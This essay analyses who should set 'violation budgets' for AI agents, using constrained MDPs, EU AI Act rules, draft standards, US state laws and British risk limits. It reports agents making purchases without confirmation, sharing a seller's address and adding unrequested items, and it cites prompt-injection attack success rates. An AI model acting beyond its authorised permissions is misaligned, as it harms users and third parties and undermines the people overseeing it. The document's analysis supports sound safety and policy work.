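# Who decides how many violations an AI system is allowed

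## What a violation budget is and how it shapes an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching websites, sending messages, running code or spending money. The people who deploy an agent give it rules, and a violation is an event in which the agent breaks a rule it should have kept. Some methods for training and running agents fix in advance how many violations the agent may commit, as a count, a rate or a probability. That number is the violation budget, usually written d, and somebody has to choose it. Regulators of chemical works, railways and nuclear plants have faced a similar question for decades, because none of these is free of risk, and they have reached several answers about who may set a limit and on what grounds. How well those answers suit AI agents depends in part on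 how the budget affects an agent's behaviour.

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy supplies. Staff send in requests, the agent compares sellers, and a manager must give permission before the agent pays. Asking takes time, and a good price may expire before the manager answers, so an agent that sometimes buys without asking will get more good deals. Each purchase without permission is a violation. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) describes a real case in which a shopper only wanted help finding a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent placed the order, paid for it out of the refund and skipped the usual confirmation step.

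### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers generally write such a problem down as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions whose standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. For the purchasing agent its parts are these:

- The state is everything relevant at a given moment: the request, the prices on offer, the permissions already given.
- The actions are what the agent can do next, such as search, ask the manager, buy or stop.
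- Transition probabilities describe how the state changes after each action. The seller may raise the price, or the manager may reply.
- The reward is a number for how well the task is going, here the money the company saves.
- The cost is a second number, which records violations. It is 1 when the agent spends without permission and 0 otherwise. ("Cost" in this literature does not mean money.)

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Write J_r(π) for the total reward that a policy earns on average, and J_c(π) for its average total cost. The problem is then to

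maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The averages are over all sources of randomness, including incoming requests, sellers' behaviour and the agent's own random choices. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, J_c is the expected number of violations.

### An average, a probability or a limit on every step

The inequality above is one of several ways to limit violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven. For the purchasing agent, the main candidates are a budget for the expected number of violations, a limit on the probability that a task contains any violation, and a limit that every action must meet. The table uses invented figures to show how differently these limits apply to three agents that each complete 1,000 tasks. A task may involve several purchases.

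| Record over 1,000 tasks | Violations per task, on average | Tasks with any violation | Within an expected budget of 0.05? | Within a 5% limit on probability? | Within a ban at every step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks with one unauthorised purchase each | 0.05 | 5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 tasks with five each | 0.05 | 1% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 tasks with ten each | 0.50 | 5% | No | Yes | No |

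An expected budget does not rule out any particular violation. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process with a maximum temperature. The constraint keeps the average cost down over many runs, but any one run may still overheat. Violations can also cluster, as in the table's middle row. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, objects to expected budgets because they allow short bursts of unsafe behaviour, and in some settings a single unsafe manoeuvre is enough to cause failure.

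A limit on probability has a different gap because it ignores any violations after the first in a task, so the agent in the bottom row passes. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of any violation cannot exceed the expected number, since every task with a violation adds at least one to the count. An expected budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of tasks contain a violation, but a 5% limit on probability does not limit how many violations those tasks contain. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relationship to build a cost function for robots. If a run has T + 1 steps and δ is the permitted probability of failure, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping its average at or below zero keeps the probability of failure at or below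 δ, though it also rules out some policies that would have met the probability limit.

A limit on every step is the strictest kind when each step scores either 1 for a violation or 0 for none, because any limit below 1 then bans violations outright. When violations are scored by size, the same kind of limit can be loose. If the company let the agent overspend by up to £2 on each purchase, for example, the agent could overspend by £2,000 across a thousand purchases without breaking the rule.

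If most tasks are harmless and a very few are disastrous, the average harm can stay small even when the disasters are severe. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the budget on a weighted average of only the worst outcomes, roughly the worst 5%, with the heaviest weights on the most severe. The method was tested on language-model agents under attack, where an attacker plants instructions to make the agent misbehave. With GPT-5.2 and instructions planted directly in the prompt, 48.4% of attacks succeeded under this budget, 77.75% under a budget on the ordinary average, and 81.25% with no budget, so in this test the ordinary average gave only slightly more protection than having no budget.

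### What the agent does with its budget

Suppose the company can choose between two policies. Under policy A, the agent nearly always asks first, and it earns £10 and commits 0.02 violations per task. Under policy B, it asks less often, and it earns £14 and commits 0.10 violations per task. The budget d is 0.05 violations per task, or five in every hundred tasks.

Policy A stays under the budget and policy B exceeds it, but the agent can also pick between them at random at the start of each task, using B for a fraction p of tasks. Its expected violations per task are then 0.02 + 0.08p, which reaches the budget of 0.05 when p is 0.375. At that point the agent earns an average of £10 + 0.375 × £4 = £11.50 per task, and no other mixture that stays within the budget earns more. Over 1,000 tasks the company can expect to gain £11,500 and bear 50 unauthorised purchases.

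The agent lands exactly on the limit, as it will whenever the budget binds, meaning that the agent would commit more violations without it. Suppose one policy stays below the limit and the policy with the highest reward would exceed it. Mixing in a little of the higher-reward policy would raise the average reward while staying within the budget, so the first policy cannot be the best one allowed. If d were above 0.10, the agent would always use policy B and the budget would have no effect. If d were below 0.02, neither policy nor any mixture of the two would stay within the budget, and the company would need a more careful agent.

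Trained systems behave much as the argument implies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports an experiment with a cost limit of 20 on each of six simulated robot tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm, finished with average costs between 18.5 and 20.8, slightly over the limit on two of the tasks. Anyone who sets a limit of d should therefore expect about d violations. The optimisation does not reward reducing violations below d, whereas the British duty to reduce industrial risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) applies even when the risk is already below the limit.

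Moving from B to A costs the company £4 a task and avoids 0.08 violations, so each violation avoided costs £4/0.08 = £50. This is the shadow price, the reward lost per unit of tightening in the budget. For instance, tightening d from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers earnings by 0.01 × £50 = £0.50 a task, from £11.50 to £11.00.

The same number turns up inside the usual solution method. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the constrained problem becomes an unconstrained one through a penalty λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and the task is to solve

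min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

At λ = £50, policy A scores 10 − 50 × (0.02 − 0.05) = £11.50 and policy B scores 14 − 50 × (0.10 − 0.05) = £11.50. Because the scores are equal, a mixture of the two policies can be optimal. B scores higher at any lower penalty, and A scores higher at any higher one. In practice the right penalty is not known beforehand, so an algorithm raises λ while the agent is over budget and lowers it while the agent is under, until the violations settle near d.

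The shadow price also shows what a choice of d implies about the harm of a violation. If each unauthorised purchase costs the company £30 to put right, policy B is worth £14 − £3 = £11 a task and policy A is worth £9.40. A company that counts only its own losses would then want no binding budget. If each costs £80, A is worth £8.40 and B £6, and the company would want as few violations as possible. The two policies are worth the same at £50. These figures exclude losses that fall on other people, such as a seller who ships goods and then has to take them back.

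### Where researchers get the number

Papers in this field tend to focus on how to meet a given d. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the threshold as "manually chosen" and note that it often needs much tuning and prior knowledge of the environment, and that researchers usually set it above zero. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, have the user set it to suit the application. They make this easier by restricting the cost to 0 or 1, so that d is roughly a probability of failure, with later failures weighing less.

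The budget often comes with a benchmark. Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks that many researchers use to compare algorithms, has a customary threshold of 25. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that positive thresholds like this confuse the problem statement with a setting of the algorithm. They think a budget suits soft costs, such as battery use or machine wear, but they require zero collisions with people.

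The experiment with a uniform limit of 20 supports part of that complaint. It checked the normal practice of giving each task its own threshold. On two of the six tasks, the uniform limit reduced every algorithm's return to nearly nothing, so the researchers could not tell good methods from bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* concludes that thresholds should scale with a task's difficulty, so that they are neither too loose nor too tight for an informative comparison. This is sound for comparing algorithms, but it would be an odd way to decide how much harm a deployed system may do, because it would allow more violations on tasks that are harder to do safely.

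Work on language-model agents has so far followed the same practice. Pan and colleagues tested different budgets, found that larger ones made the agent more useful but less safe, and recommended about 20 as a "sweet point". The budget is measured in units of a risk score, which combines fixed rules about tools and sensitive data with a language model's judgement of each step. These units do not convert directly into a number of unauthorised purchases or leaked files, so a customer could not learn from the budget how often the agent is likely to misbehave.

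### Budgets that the operator can change

In the older methods, the developer fixes the budget d before training and must retrain the system to change it. Several newer methods make the budget an input that can be changed after training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at a handful of thresholds and had the system learn how the value of each action varies with the threshold, so that one policy could serve thresholds it was not trained on. Their motivating example is a car that needs one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city.

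Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the same aim using only recorded data. The operator sets targets for reward and violations, and the model predicts actions to match them. Their analysis shows that the gap between what the operator asks for and what the agent delivers can grow as the requested combination becomes rarer in the records, and that it grows with the square of the number of steps. If the purchasing agent's records hold few examples of good deals closed with permission, an operator who asks for high earnings and few violations may get neither. To counter this, their method adds penalties and gives more weight to the better examples.

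The closest work on language-model agents concerns budgets for resources, not for rule violations. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models to respect a limit on words generated, calls to other software or steps taken. The agent reads its total and remaining budget in plain language at every turn, and the training carried over to budgets it had not seen. If training enforces only the average over all budgets, however, an agent can overrun the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones, a problem that would also apply to budgets for violations. Some of the training schemes compared in the study address this by learning a separate penalty for each budget, which rises the more often the agent exceeds that budget.

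With a dial like this, the operator (the business or person who deploys the agent) chooses d instead of the developer. One company could run a purchasing agent at 0.01 while another runs the same agent at 0.10. The operator knows the task and can see how much a tighter setting reduces earnings. But the operator also keeps those earnings, while other people may suffer some of the harm.

### From a total to a single action

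An agent with a cumulative budget still needs a way to decide whether to make a particular purchase. Recent methods provide one by tracking the remaining budget and checking each action against it before the agent acts.

Tomashevskiy's method divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and shrinks the result when conditions look risky. It then replaces any action that would use more than this amount with a safer one. In four simulated driving environments, this cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069 compared with the same driving policy without any filter. Because the baseline had no filter, the improvement is stronger evidence for filtering actions in general than for deriving the filter from a budget.

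The conversion can also change what the budget permits. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed five violations in 100 tasks, each task is one step, and the adjustment for risky conditions is left out. The limit starts at 5/100 = 0.05, and each violation counts as 1, so at first the filter blocks every unauthorised purchase. If the budget stays untouched, the limit rises as fewer tasks remain, until it exceeds 1 for the last four tasks and the filter lets any unauthorised purchase through. The method makes more sense with a graded score, such as the estimated chance that a purchase lacks permission. Early on, the filter would then allow a purchase with a 3% chance and block one with an 8% chance.

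In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) look further ahead, testing each action by the lowest expected future cost if the agent took it and then behaved as carefully as possible. The agent rules out any action for which that cost exceeds the remaining budget, and seeks reward among the rest. They show that when outcomes are uncertain, subtracting past costs from the budget is not enough to keep the original limit, so in that case they track a different quantity.

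In the system that Pan and colleagues built for language-model agents, the software samples several possible results of a proposed step and compares the worst of their risk scores with the remaining budget. A step that fits within the budget goes ahead, but if it would use up the budget exactly, the workflow stops afterwards. If the step would exceed the budget, the software undoes it and has the agent try something else. After repeated failures, for example three, it returns a fixed safe reply. Risky steps early in a task therefore leave less of the budget for later steps. Even with the budget in force, 48.4% of attacks against GPT-5.2 succeeded. The check limits estimated risk, so the number of actual violations depends on how accurate the estimates are.

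### Three choices inside one number

Whoever sets d must also decide what counts as a violation, since a narrow definition makes any budget easy to keep. In September 2026 Meta's agent Muse negotiated a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a collection without the seller realising that anyone was coming. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or had acted on authorisation it already held. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor whose agent added 72 eggs to a shopping cart, although there were no eggs on his list. He checked out the cart himself, so a rule that requires only the user's approval before payment would count no violations. Better records settle only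 some of these cases. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that Google's payment protocol for agents can show what information each party to a disputed purchase received, but does not help when the agent buys something the user did not approve.

A violation budget also depends on the period and population over which violations are counted. A rate of 0.05 per task means five violations a month for a company with 100 tasks a month, and the total grows with each additional copy of the agent. An average can hide who bears the violations. If nine departments have a rate of 0.01 and a tenth has a rate of 0.41, the average is still 0.05. Many formulations also give later violations less weight, multiplying by a factor slightly below 1 for each step that passes. With a factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps after the start counts for about 37% as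 much as one at the start, though the company loses the same amount of money.

The question of how many violations to allow arises only then. In the example, lowering d from 0.05 to 0.03 would cost the company £1 a task and prevent 20 unauthorised purchases in every 1,000 tasks. The optimisation can calculate those two figures for any value of d, but someone has to choose the value. The company that earns the £1 may well choose a different one from the people who have to deal with the purchases.

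## The case for developers setting the budget, and what AI law asks of them

The company that runs the purchasing agent currently chooses its own budget, and there are good reasons to keep it that way. The developer can run the agent under different settings to measure the drawbacks of a tighter budget and how many violations it prevents. The deployer knows what the purchases are for, whether the sellers accept returns and how long a manager takes to answer. A regulator would have to get nearly all of this information from the developer and the deployer, and a limit that suits office stationery could be badly wrong for medicines.

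Developers already adjust their safeguards to the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A single legal limit for the model would probably be too strict for a vetted security team or too loose for the general public.

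Developers can also change an allowed violation rate faster than a legislature can. Anthropic released at least three new versions of its strongest models between September and November 2026. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules on acceptable risk will not apply until December 2027. A violation rate in the 2021 proposal would have predated the language-model agents it would now govern.

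The remaining argument is that a company that chooses its own budget can be held liable if the choice turns out badly, and it cannot blame anyone else. If a regulator had set d at 0.05, a company that stayed within 0.05 could answer any complaint by saying it had met the official limit.

Some of these arguments favour the developer, who knows the system, and others favour the deployer, who knows how it will be used. The AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer that only uses the system has lighter duties, though in some circumstances the law treats a deployer as a provider.

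### What a rating of "low" settles

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the ability to help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, the ability to help with novel ones. It therefore gave the model the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1.

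A capability threshold can include a number. For AI research, for example, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. That number measures what the model can do, whereas a violation budget limits how often something goes wrong. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use explicit limits on risk to help set their capability thresholds.

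Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, in words. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk "very low", although the summary read "low" until the company corrected it on 25 June. By September, in the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the company stated that high-stakes risks from misalignment "remain low", as the software directory TrustList reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

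A rating like this commits the company to a public judgement that outsiders can compare from one release to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the overall rating with eight claims. Three of them are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The report also lists ways in which it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Critics can therefore dispute a particular claim instead of the overall rating of "low".

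The rating leaves open most of what a violation budget would settle. The summaries do not specify a probability for "low", a period or number of running copies over which to count the risk, or how high the risk would have to be for Anthropic to withhold a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with a worse rating than its predecessor, so "very low" was evidently not the limit. Judging whether the estimated risk is acceptable also requires a limit to compare it with.

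It also covers only catastrophic harm. An agent could make an unauthorised purchase in one of every twenty tasks and still be correctly rated "low". Anthropic publishes misbehaviour rates measured in its tests, but a customer cannot use the rating to work out how often an agent would make unauthorised purchases on its behalf.

Anthropic has been moving further towards overall judgement. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One reason to rely less on fixed tests is that Mythos Preview had already reached the top of the scale on many of them. The change makes sense for assessing risk, but it also gives the developer more discretion over the result.

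Outside evaluators supply some of the evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research and found it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Anthropic still decided how much risk to accept.

### Who judges under Article 9

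Article 9 of the AI Act is the closest European law comes to a rule on violation budgets. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs, education or essential services, or act as safety components in products. It would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the agent that buys office supplies.

The provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, adopt measures against them and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Some risk will remain, and the final text, as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires measures such that this residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The wording does not specify who makes this judgement. Because the provider has to run the risk management system, it judges first, and a national authority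 may challenge its judgement later.

Another paragraph of the same article requires providers to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. For the recruitment agent, a provider might decide before testing that the agent may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. This closely resembles a violation budget. But the Act does not specify the 2%, and a provider that could show 5% to be appropriate would also meet the requirement. Article 9 thus requires a number for testing but leaves the developer to choose and defend it.

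None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, a delay of 12 months.

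### Where a provider may stop

The Commission's original proposal was stricter and would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that nobody could comply with this as written, because there is always one more precaution to take. The company with the purchasing agent could add a second manager's approval, a day's delay, and a telephone call to every seller. A literal reading would require each of these steps, however much time or money it took to prevent each violation.

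Their main evidence comes from European medical device law, which already used the phrase. Under its definition, a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The AI proposal copied the phrase without the definition. In 2010 the Commission had also objected to an international standard that let device makers consider cost, and the standards body later clarified that device makers in Europe could not take economic considerations into account.

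The industry group for device certifiers reported that, under the strict rule, manufacturers no longer knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that such a rule encourages companies to hide their reasoning, even though the law is meant to make AI trustworthy.

In practice, manufacturers show that they have done everything possible by meeting the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI providers to do the same, but found the term nearly circular because it seems to mean good current practice in the industry. The leading companies would then decide how much risk is acceptable, even though the rule appears to exclude commercial judgement.

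They preferred a reasonableness test drawn from negligence law, which weighs four factors: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. They illustrated the last factor with speed limits. A limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but cars would lose most of their usefulness. Their other example was an electrosurgical tool, which is safer at lower power but stops working if the power is too low.

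Such a test can give risk more weight than cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the law to resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They suggested the British ALARP test as a possible compromise, since it excuses a provider from a precaution only when the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a provider has done everything feasible and the remaining risk is still too high for the benefits, the test also implies that the system should not go into use.

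The final Act partly addresses their objection. It replaces "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible". The provider has to consider only reasonably foreseeable risks that it may reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and its measures must be "appropriate and targeted". These qualifications give the provider some grounds for not reducing risks further.

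But a measure can be technically feasible and still cost more than is reasonable, as a telephone call to every seller would. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had noticed this problem in the European Parliament's similar wording, which they thought workable only if other references to reasonableness softened it. Parliament's draft would have required that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final article leaves out both phrases, as well as Parliament's proposal to weigh safety measures against a system's potential benefits.

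Legal scholars still disagree about how far a provider may take cost into account. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" through proportionality and ALARP, which would provide a test for this. This reading is sensible, but a provider that relied on it before a court had ruled would be taking a risk. The Act's final text does less to settle who should judge whether a risk is acceptable than Parliament's draft would have done.

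### A standard that leaves the level blank

A technical standard could in principle fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, are writing one on risk management for the AI Act. Their draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), published in May as prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Under the draft, the provider also evaluates whether the residual risk is acceptable, whereas Article 9 does not name who makes that judgement.

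The provider's managers must adopt a policy for setting the criteria, and the draft has separate procedures for individual risks and for the overall risk. Such requirements would make it harder to test a system first and then choose a threshold it happens to meet, but they do not stop a provider from choosing a lenient threshold at the start. The draft also defines the state of the art by generally accepted good practice in technology, much as Fraser and Bello y Villarino had feared.

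Engineers have many methods for setting acceptable risks to health and safety but lack them for fundamental rights, as Prinzie points out in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a standards forum. If a system wrongly rejects a student, the benefits to other people do not normally make up for the loss of that student's right to education. The draft standard's annex on criteria for fundamental rights is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

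Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists prEN 18228 as still under development and a companion standard on quality management as published. According to DIN (2026), the German standards institute, the public enquiry in Germany closed on 11 November 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted a fast track for delayed AI standards. Under it, a standard that passes its enquiry needs no formal vote, and comments made during the enquiry are deferred to the next version. If the organisations use this route for prEN 18228, objections to the provider's role as judge may not affect the first edition.

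Once the organisations publish a standard, the European Commission reviews it and may list it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this listing creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law. A provider that followed the prescribed process could then gain legal protection for a level of risk it had chosen itself, without any public body having approved that level in advance.

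Who writes the standard therefore matters a good deal. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe standards committees as made up largely of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has handled a complaint from someone who had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the AI committee.

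### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models that most agents run on. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and can show that they do so by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Every signatory must address four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

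For each of these, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must base the tiers on the model's capabilities and may add other measures, such as its propensities (how it tends to behave) or risk estimates. They then explain why a model below a given tier is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and proceed with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable.

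Here the developer has to set a criterion and keep to it, which is more than disclosure. A tier can describe what a model is able to do instead of giving a probability of harm, and the code accepts risk estimates in words as well as figures. A developer could use a violation rate as one of its measures of propensity, but the code does not require this. A rating such as "low" can therefore be part of a compliant assessment, as long as measurable tiers accompany it.

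The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

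California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses them. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

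SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in certain specified ways. The statute sets numerical thresholds for severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", so a developer cannot tell from it whether a yearly chance of one in a thousand would be too high.

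New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's 2025 bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given courts a standard for acceptable risk. The version agreed with the governor instead follows California in requiring disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

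Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can find that a company has broken its promises, which improves on self-reporting, but the law sets no maximum level of risk for the auditor to apply. Some pending federal bills would let the government block a dangerous model.

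| Instrument | Sets a number for acceptable risk? | What the developer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | No | Set probabilistic thresholds for testing and reach an acceptable residual risk | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
| Draft standard prEN 18228 | No | Set objective criteria for acceptable risk | Not yet adopted; voluntary |
| EU code of practice | No | Set measurable tiers and proceed only if risk is acceptable | Rules it supports: 2 August 2025; fines: 2 August 2026 |
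| California SB 53 | No | Disclose its framework and follow it | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Disclose its framework and report incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Disclose its framework and undergo audits | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The three state laws address catastrophes, and the EU code addresses risks on a similar scale. Any liability the company has for the unauthorised purchase of printer paper would come only from the general law of contract, consumer protection and negligence.

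### When the party that gains sets the risk for others

The main objection is that the developer or deployer keeps the benefit of a looser budget while other people bear part of the harm. Suppose each unauthorised purchase costs the company £30 to put right and costs the seller £40 in wasted shipping and returned goods. If the company counts only its own £30, it prefers the looser policy B to the more careful policy A, as in the earlier example. Including the seller's loss, A is worth £10 − 0.02 × £70 = £8.60 and B is worth £14 − 0.10 × £70 = £7. The company can therefore calculate its own costs honestly and still choose the policy that is worse overall.

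Fraser and Bello y Villarino raise this difficulty with their own proposal. A reasonableness test leaves room for judgement, and a commercial provider has an interest in settling doubtful points in the way that lowers its costs. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept and speed up its product reviews, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. They accept that Google may previously have been more cautious than the public interest required. But they object that Google made the change because of competition with OpenAI, which has no bearing on how much risk the public should bear.

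Defenders of the developer's role can reply that liability corrects the incentive. If sellers recovered their £40 every time, the company would bear the full £70 and would choose policy A without a regulator. If half of them recovered it, the company's expected cost would be £50 per violation and the two policies would be worth the same to it, at £9 a task. If fewer than half did, the company would choose policy B. Many sellers would not pursue a claim for £40, and some would never learn that an agent had acted without permission.

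Liability works better when a loss is large enough to be worth claiming, easy to trace and within the company's means to pay. It works less well for harms spread thinly over many people, and for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer before it had compensated everyone. The law also excludes some losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, for injury and for damage to property or data. A business that had shipped goods for nothing would need another ground for its claim.

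Another reply is that companies depend on their reputations. A developer whose agents regularly spend money without permission should lose customers, and the shift in Anthropic's rating from "very low" to "low" shows that a company will sometimes publish an unwelcome judgement of its own products. But customers respond mainly to what happens to them. The purchasing company may be content with policy B because it gets the cheaper supplies, and the sellers have no say in which agent it uses. Competition can also push a company towards more risk, as Google's recalibration illustrates.

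Disclosure makes both liability and reputation work better, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. They can also act quickly. Two days after the release of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) published *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of the model's system card with one section headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". California's law goes further and allows fines for large developers that depart from their published frameworks.

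However, a developer can protect itself by being vague. If it publishes a budget of 0.05 violations per task and its agent reaches 0.08, anyone with the records can show that it broke its promise. A promise only to keep risk "low" is much harder to prove broken. Disclosure would help sellers and other outsiders most if it included the budget, the definition of a violation and the number of violations recorded. But neither the EU rules nor the three state laws require a developer to publish this information for its agents.

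## The case for numerical limits set by a safety regulator

A company that sets its own violation budget can in good faith choose the policy that costs sellers more than it saves. A regulator could instead set a limit that applies no matter how much the company stands to earn. British safety regulators have set such limits on the risk of death from industrial plants since the late 1980s. They also published their reasons, so readers can check how well those reasons support the numbers.

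### How Britain came to publish its limits

In the 1980s Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. He concluded that the public had too little information to understand how the state regulated nuclear safety. In his report, he asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated both workplaces and nuclear sites, to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992.

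Layfield's request broke with custom because, as HSE recalled, people had generally left questions about the size of industrial risks to experts. Many of those experts thought the figures were too uncertain for the public to understand, or expected that publishing them would stir up objections to things that did not really bother anyone. HSE thought that people who bear a risk are entitled to the best technical advice about it. It proposed the numbers itself but left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

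A second inquiry, which Michael Barnes led into a new station at Hinkley Point, examined the figures closely. HSE then extended the framework from nuclear power to all the work activities it regulated, in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The framework divides risks into three regions:

- An unacceptable risk is one that the operator must reduce or stop running, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue.
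- A tolerable risk is one that people live with to secure a benefit. The operator must control it and keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate.
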